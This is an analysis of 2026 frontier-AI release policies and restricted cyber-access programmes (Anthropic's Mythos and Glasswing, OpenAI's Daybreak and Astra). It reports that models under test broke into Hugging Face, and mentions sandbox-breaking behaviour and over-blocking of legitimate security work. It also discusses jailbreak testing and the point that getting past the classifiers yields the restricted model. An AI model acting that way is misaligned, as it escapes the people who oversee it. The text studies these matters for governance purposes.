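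OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups" as one possible safeguard under trust-based access, together with identity checks and limits on how much each customer can use the model. OpenAI says the list is illustrative and shouldn't be read as a checklist for any particular launch, so it can offer staged deployment as evidence of safety but has no duty to use it.

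If OpenAI approved a preview because its users were trustworthy, that reason no longer holds when anyone can sign up, which creates an indirect barrier to general availability. The framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment conditions means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning, releasing weights and significant new features. Opening a preview to everyone isn't among them, but it would fit the wording.

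The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set different standards for different audiences. It required intensive red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) before general access to models that needed the company's stronger protections, known as ASL-3. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it required a combination of access controls and monitoring. The current version still allows trusted users to be exempt from some of the filters, but it no longer sets a standard for each audience. Anthropic now prefers to ask for a convincing argument about risk, because it found lists of required controls too rigid for future models.

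Anthropic's policy also has no row for cyberattacks in its table of dangerous capabilities. The four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy therefore sets no threshold that would require a limited preview for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack, as Claude Mythos Preview was. Anthropic can choose whether to restrict such a model.

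xAI's 2025 framework shows how loosely a company can word a plan to stage access. It spoke of "tiered availability", under which the full functionality of a future model might go only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. "Might" commits the company to nothing.

### Before general availability

Before a public release, OpenAI first runs automated tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as simulated attacks by experts or laboratory trials. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could happen, the measures that would prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains.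 The group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's framework describes these steps in detail but leaves the final standard vague. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is fair about the outcome, since an outsider can't tell how often a safeguard may fail before the remaining risk is no longer "sufficiently" small, but it understates the value of the procedure. The framework requires OpenAI to assess the safeguards before releasing a High model, and an employee or board member can point out if the report is missing.

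The newer Frontier Governance Framework states more directly that OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The framework also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, guided for most of the risks by descriptions of three capability tiers. The second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical. For harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, OpenAI has no settled tiers and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

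This document requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to name reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". The requirement resembles an expiry condition but falls short of a sunset clause, because OpenAI doesn't promise to withdraw the model if one of those conditions occurs. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate.

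xAI's 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects before deployment, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Outsiders could check both figures, but the honesty limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have met it.

Anthropic's current policy contains no general rule that a model must be safe enough before release. The company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also "expects" to meet a broader standard, which requires a developer to argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee this, saying that attackers keep adapting. For the most advanced models, it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide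 recommendations alone. Its firmest promises to delay a model apply only in certain situations that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic must say publicly whether it believes a model's benefits justify the risks, and why. It also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even where its own contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. A company could in principle meet both commitments and still release a dangerous model, as long as it published a frank account of the release.

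Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, came closer to a rule about general availability itself. It allowed general availability only after a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate for each critical capability level (Google's name for a capability threshold) that the model had reached. Meta's 2025 framework barred the release of a high-risk model until the company had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Both rules are worded more strictly than Anthropic's current one, although each company judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

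### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the board's members. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a decision to proceed if it rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk. This extra check is sensible because a company in a race can always make that argument.

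Google's arrangements are harder to judge. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version as an improvement, partly because of a stricter security level, but calls its new governance section thin. The analysis finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

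OpenAI and Anthropic also make the release decision themselves. OpenAI will have third parties test a model's abilities if it thinks a deployment warrants this and if such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. It must also obtain one whenever the trust asks. The reviewers comment on the report but can't block a release. Anthropic aims for them to finish within 30 days of receiving the report.

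### What companies publish, and when

OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it "will" release information about its tests for major deployments, including its reasons for deploying the model and, for models beyond the High threshold, the safeguards. The framework sets no deadline and lets the company summarise or redact the results. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI publishes details in a system card or similar document when a model launches.

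It also decides every six months whether to update the separate Model Report for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code. The second exception could matter a good deal to a company that releases models often.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the risks of all its publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It describes the dangers, the evidence about each model, the protections in place and the company's overall judgment. Reports aren't tied to individual releases, so staff have more time to write them, but a new model can come out between reports.

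Anthropic must also publish an analysis of a model when it publicly deploys one that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed.

The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater, not when staff first use the model. If staff start using a model on March 10 and Anthropic makes that determination on May 1, the analysis is due by May 31, 82 days after first use. The policy sets no time limit for making the determination, but any internal model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research belongs in a Risk Report.

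Since July 2026, an Anthropic Risk Report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A model deployed just after the date a report describes could go about seven months without a full report, unless it is different enough to need a separate analysis. The policy doesn't define "publicly deploy", so it's unclear whether a preview for selected organisations would trigger that analysis.

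Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the protections described in its latest report, or to track noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next report. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic can therefore weaken a safeguard it has described, though readers can expect to learn of the change eventually.

Meta has begun to publish reports on individual models. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents a Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark together with Meta's new framework, which addresses chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Google made a softer commitment on disclosure in 2025, saying it would "aim to" share information with the appropriate governments if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety.

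### Schedules, minimum periods and criteria for moving on

Most of the deadlines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are for reports and reviews. Neither company commits to releasing a model as a preview first, to a minimum preview length, or to a date for general availability. Their frameworks contain no equivalent of the 12-week head start that performed best for Mythos Preview in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

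The frameworks also don't say what a company must observe in one group of users before it admits the next. OpenAI comes closest, with the safety reviews it described in November 2026 and a rule that it must reassess when deployment conditions change. It also suggests monitoring carefully for abuse during a gradual rollout to test whether its safeguards work, but it doesn't say how much abuse would stop the rollout.

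Staged release is not a standard feature of the wider industry's policies either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The elements it identifies include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards for deployment, and conditions for halting deployment or development, but not staged release. Companies typically plan to test models during training and both before and after deployment. On accountability, METR found "intentions to explore" oversight by boards or third parties, which is weaker than a commitment.

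METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment, so conditions for halting are less common across company policies than the comparison suggests.

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about staging and gives three examples: limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring after release, and not offering the model's parameters for download at first. Widening access this way ties each step to evidence from the one before, which the companies' own frameworks mostly don't do. All three measures are optional, but the Code does require companies to proceed only if the model's risks are acceptable and to consider the release strategy when choosing safeguards.

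Companies have good reasons not to fix the length of a stage in advance. A rival's release can make further waiting pointless, and a serious fault can make the planned period too short. Neither is a reason to avoid publishing a criterion for ending a stage. A company could say, for example, that it will not open a hacking-capable model to everyone until the makers of the most widely used software have had time to fix the flaws it found, or until monitoring has caught a set share of simulated attacks. The company could still revise the criterion, but outsiders would see that it had done so.

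Apart from xAI's numeric tests, the main rules compare as follows.

| Framework | Internal use | Limited preview | General availability | Who decides | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Critical: safeguards during development. High in cybersecurity: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Same rule as any external deployment, but trust in the users can serve as a safeguard | High or Critical: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | "Will" release test results for major deployments; no deadline |
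| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Covered "in some cases" | No separate rule | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | As above | Details at launch; a decision every six months on updating the Model Report |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No set test; approval of "relevant" decisions | No separate rule; trusted users can be exempt from some filters | "Will" maintain existing chemical and biological protections; "expects" to meet a broader standard | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; analysis on public deployment of a significantly more capable model; 30 days after finding significantly greater risk in an internal model |
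| Google, versions 2.0 and 3.0 (2025) | Safety case review before large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | No separate rule in version 2.0 | Only with an adequate safety case for each critical level reached | A corporate governance body | "Aims to" inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta, first framework (2025) | High risk: core research team only | High risk: no release | High risk: no release until the risk is moderate | A leadership team | First Safety & Preparedness Report came with the 2026 framework |

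## Limited access for selected organisations: Claude Mythos and the cyber access programmes

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks contain no separate conditions for a limited preview, so the companies set the working rules in launch announcements, application forms and help pages. In 2026 both companies mainly restricted models that are good at finding software flaws. They gave their most permissive models to organisations they had picked, and later let more defenders apply.

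A company running such a programme must decide who may ask for access, what proof they must give, what work they may do, which safeguards it will relax for them and when it will withdraw access. It checks the person because it often can't tell the user's purpose from the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user may want to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it.

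### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the makers of important software to fix their products first.

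Outside evidence at least partly supports Anthropic's description of the model. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Project Glasswing, the partner programme, began with eleven named organisations besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source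 security groups.

Anthropic hoped eventually to offer models in the same class as Mythos to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It would try new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, but it set no date for wider release and no test that the safeguards would have to pass. Its only firm deadline was to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws the partners had fixed.

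The report came on May 22, after 45 days. Anthropic wrote that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic withheld most details because many flaws were still open. It was more precise about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects | Number |
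|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but also said that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. These projects were short of people to check and repair code, so a longer head start would probably have helped them more than a better model.

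On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic and, in most cases, could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most a tenth of one per cent of that number.

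### Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade.

Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards. When someone sends Fable a request, classifiers (separate AI systems) check it for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model through its answers. If they flag the request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and planned a similar programme for biologists. Anthropic can therefore move a customer from Fable to Mythos by changing their permissions, and can later reverse the change.

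The weak point of this design is that anyone who gets around the classifiers effectively has access to Mythos. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent every such method, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch the people using them. It therefore began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

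On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. A week later it called them "robust enough". Both statements could be true if testing finished in between, but Anthropic had not published the standard the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards improved that week or the company lowered its standard. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

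The gap between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 was nine weeks, shorter than the 12-week head start that did best in *The Oracle's Gambit*. But Fable's users didn't get the hacking abilities, so the partners kept their lead in security work. Leaving aside a suspension of both models in June on the US government's orders, access widened as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Generally available | Restricted version, and who could use it |
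|---|---|---|
| April 7 | None of this class | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5: about 200 Glasswing partners |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1: vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences |
| October 6 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1: also security professionals who pass an application, including individuals |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2: approved security professionals and life scientists |

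Anthropic also made Fable less restrictive. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, had said that the first version was deliberately conservative and might block legitimate security work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though it still refuses penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks) and most biology research. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attackers.

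The price of the restricted model fell too. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) once a partner's credits ran out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8.

In August Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for Enterprise customers, began using Mythos 5 to search their code and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access to the model, because users receive a list of findings and can't steer the model towards an attack. These customers don't need approval from the verification programme. Volunteer maintainers rarely have an Enterprise plan, but Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

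### How Anthropic checks applicants

The Cyber Verification Program began in April with a single level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic extended it to Mythos and divided it into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
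| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must have a paid plan, describe their security work and show a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must also prove that it runs a serious security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Small testing firms can qualify through a separate route with a year-old business registration,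 public information about their services, two certified testers and recent evidence of their work, such as a client reference.

Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards for these users. Its usage policy still applies, and at every tier Anthropic bans activities such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. A security firm needs separate permission to serve customers, and those customers may not prompt the model themselves.

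VKTR links to a report that an unauthorised group got into Anthropic's most dangerous model days after launch. Anthropic also requires all applicants to use a second login step, and Red Team applicants must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. In April it turned away organisations that had arranged for it to keep no data, but by October it had made an exception for those already exempt from retention on its Fable or Mythos models.

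Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove members that serve customers without permission. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal for a member who loses access.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals much sooner, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check to get fewer refusals in security work. A more permissive level was by invitation only, and all users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

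On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its own cyber access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out a more open approach than Anthropic's. OpenAI wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

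OpenAI's principle applied better to its lower access tiers than to the top one, where it still decided who got its most permissive models. The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, and limited it at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In June an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber went to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, quotes a TechCrunch headline from the end of April that mocked OpenAI for restricting access after "dissing" Anthropic for doing so. The suggestion of a sudden reversal is a little unfair, because OpenAI had planned a limited start for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

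By summer the access programme had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity effort. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers on August 10. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, provides the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen ordinary users' security requests. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rated High but not Critical in cybersecurity.

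Removing the filters has a limited effect because Sol itself has also learned to refuse some requests. On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test covers the riskiest kinds of work, so Blue may still help a good deal with everyday defence, but a defender needs Red for advanced testing.

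OpenAI admits both individuals and organisations to the two tiers, whereas Anthropic allows only organisations to do offensive testing. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors use and requires users to attest that their work is authorised. Since September 1, it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

Vetting users doesn't stop a model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* recounts that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, with reduced refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry this risk as well as the risk of misuse. In August it urged Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model carries them out, but did not require it.

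GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, first for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI added stricter identity and account checks and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. It said "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak. It had used the same word for individual defenders in April, so its public figures don't show how much the programme grew.

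OpenAI reaches more organisations through security firms. In August it listed 16 companies in its Daybreak Cyber Partner programme, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare. These companies can use the restricted models in their products and services, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that their customers don't get direct access to the models.

### Whether the criteria came first

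Anthropic published fairly detailed criteria for applicants to its programme only when the new tiers opened, more than six weeks after it announced on August 21 that Mythos access would follow. For the June expansion of Glasswing, it explained how it had chosen the new partners in the same post that announced them, so organisations that wanted to join could not have prepared to meet its standard.

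OpenAI published its principles in April, before it set up the Daybreak tiers. But in its August announcement, it listed the kinds of checks it makes without specifying what evidence would qualify someone for Daybreak Red.

Both companies were even vaguer about when they would widen a programme as a whole, and neither announced a measurable result that would trigger it. Anthropic said from the start that general release was conditional on better safeguards, but it alone judged when they were good enough. OpenAI said it would adapt its programme to what it learned from early participants.

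### Partner lists, excluded defenders and commercial advantage

Outsiders can't fully check whom Anthropic chose, because it named 11 of its first 50 or so partners and none of the 150 newcomers in its June announcement. The Financial Times revealed that the newcomers included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic didn't explain the omission in either announcement. One plausible reason is that a full list would tell attackers whose accounts to steal. Anthropic could have avoided that risk by publishing the number of partners in each industry and country, which would have given outsiders some idea of whom it had left out. OpenAI named its first participating organisations in April, as Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with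 major names*.

Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks criticised the size of the programmes more directly, saying that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He welcomed Fable 5 for that reason, although it blocks much of the work that security teams most wanted from Mythos. Anthropic has responded by adding partners and then opening applications. From October 6, independent researchers with a paid plan could apply for Mythos, 26 weeks after the first partners' access became public. This is a large improvement for small defenders, but it came late for those who had hoped to use the head start.

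Defenders outside the United States face extra obstacles. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a European firm that wants this access to test power grids must go through a review involving a foreign government. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, and that it is working with US officials to make more organisations abroad eligible.

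Some of the people OpenAI has admitted also say their access is too limited. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report in which security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The 2.0% completion rate suggests there is some support for their complaint when it comes to advanced work. OpenAI responds that those who need more access can apply for Red. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio defends the lower tier in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. He says it closes the gap that kept Hugging Face's staff from using frontier models while they were under attack.

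The commercial objection is the hardest to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It argues that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI restrict dangerous abilities while making money from them, at a time when both were considering going public. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners and joined OpenAI's partner programme, which gave them an advantage over competitors without access to either.

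Anthropic points to the credits and donations it gives others, and OpenAI to the $1 billion in Daybreak credits it is offering defenders. Both also argue that partners pass the benefits on to customers. This may well make customers safer, but it also gives them another reason to buy from the chosen partners, which increases the advantage that critics object to. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but in October it was still choosing the members itself, with the US government involved only in the top tier.

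## From a paused model to general release: OpenAI's Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. The rating concerned cybersecurity. Three days after announcing it, OpenAI began giving the model to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The company published dated statements along the way, so outsiders can compare most steps with the clause that applied:

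| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the Preparedness Framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| July or August | Paused some frontier training for two weeks | No clause clearly required this |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating; paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical |
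| August 28 | Restarted its largest training run | A halt to development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient | Advice from the Safety Advisory Group, then a decision by the chief executive or a delegate |
| September 3 | Launched Astra for selected organisations and published the system card | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment; published test results |
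| September 4 | Began opening Astra to Plus subscribers | No separate rule for widening access |

### The August pauses

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from its own tests and expert assessments that Astra might have Critical abilities. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

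OpenAI did less than the literal wording of its framework requires, which is to "halt further development" until a Critical standard exists. It paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls. One defence is that on August 7 OpenAI only suspected Astra was Critical, and the framework requires only extra safeguards for suspected cases. Another is that the new controls were the missing standard. OpenAI seems to have treated them that way, since work could resume once it met them, but the company didn't write them into the framework.

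The two-week training pause was probably a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had paused the training, including some of Astra's, after the incident to secure its training systems, but it gave no start or end date. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions the framework's commitment to pause at the Critical level and adds that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. If OpenAI's account is right, the pause shows that the company reacts to incidents, and is weaker evidence that its framework can stop a training run.

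OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On August 18 it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and on August 28 it restarted the run under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experiments stayed on hold. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause delayed those versions and not the model OpenAI launched six days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some releases, "but neither is stopping."

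### The rating and the launch

To test for Critical ability, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it had the attack working on the official release. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

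The outside evidence was a little weaker. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on its own tests for the rating and chose the more cautious conclusion.

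OpenAI announced the rating on September 1 and said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The company's leadership had decided this after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, as the framework prescribes. Both used an internal report on the safeguards, of which OpenAI published only a summary.

On September 3 OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes the company's promise to bring the model to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users "over the coming days". The first Plus subscribers had it a day later, according to Notebookcheck, which cites a post by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. They could use it in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for long tasks and programming, but needed the more expensive Pro plan to use it in ordinary chat. Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on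 ChatGPT Plus* describes the rollout as gradual.

OpenAI gave paying users one extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited. This was fair to customers, but it also meant a longer first stage would have cost the company more.

On September 29, OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents, which also run on Astra, and added an appendix about them to Astra's system card. Under the framework, significant new features can require a new assessment.

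### What the 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI had to show that people couldn't easily misuse Astra for serious attacks. Its headline result was that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used AI attackers to write a fixed set of prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. It then gave the prompts to each model without the extra filters that protect the public version. The 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, far above Sol's, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

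The comparison still overstates Astra's advantage, because the attackers had aimed at older models. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's low score is partly a result of how it built the test. To guard against the possibility that Astra had simply learned the attackers' habits, OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

The figure also doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and the public version has filters and account bans that would stop many of them. But a skilled person may invent a method that isn't in the test. A refusal rate also weights every request equally, although one working attack on a power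 grid would matter more than many minor lapses.

OpenAI also ran a second test, closer to real attacks, in which attackers could read Astra's replies and adapt over several turns. Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt, and OpenAI reports that it did better than earlier models. The company also searched for new jailbreaks with all safeguards on and found some that got Astra to help write exploits. It says it has added protections against them, but thinks any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks.

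The safeguards do block most direct requests. When OpenAI asked Astra to write demonstration exploits, a common task for defenders, the model completed 2.4% of the requests with an ordinary user's access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Ordinary subscribers therefore couldn't use most of this ability unless they found a way around the safeguards.

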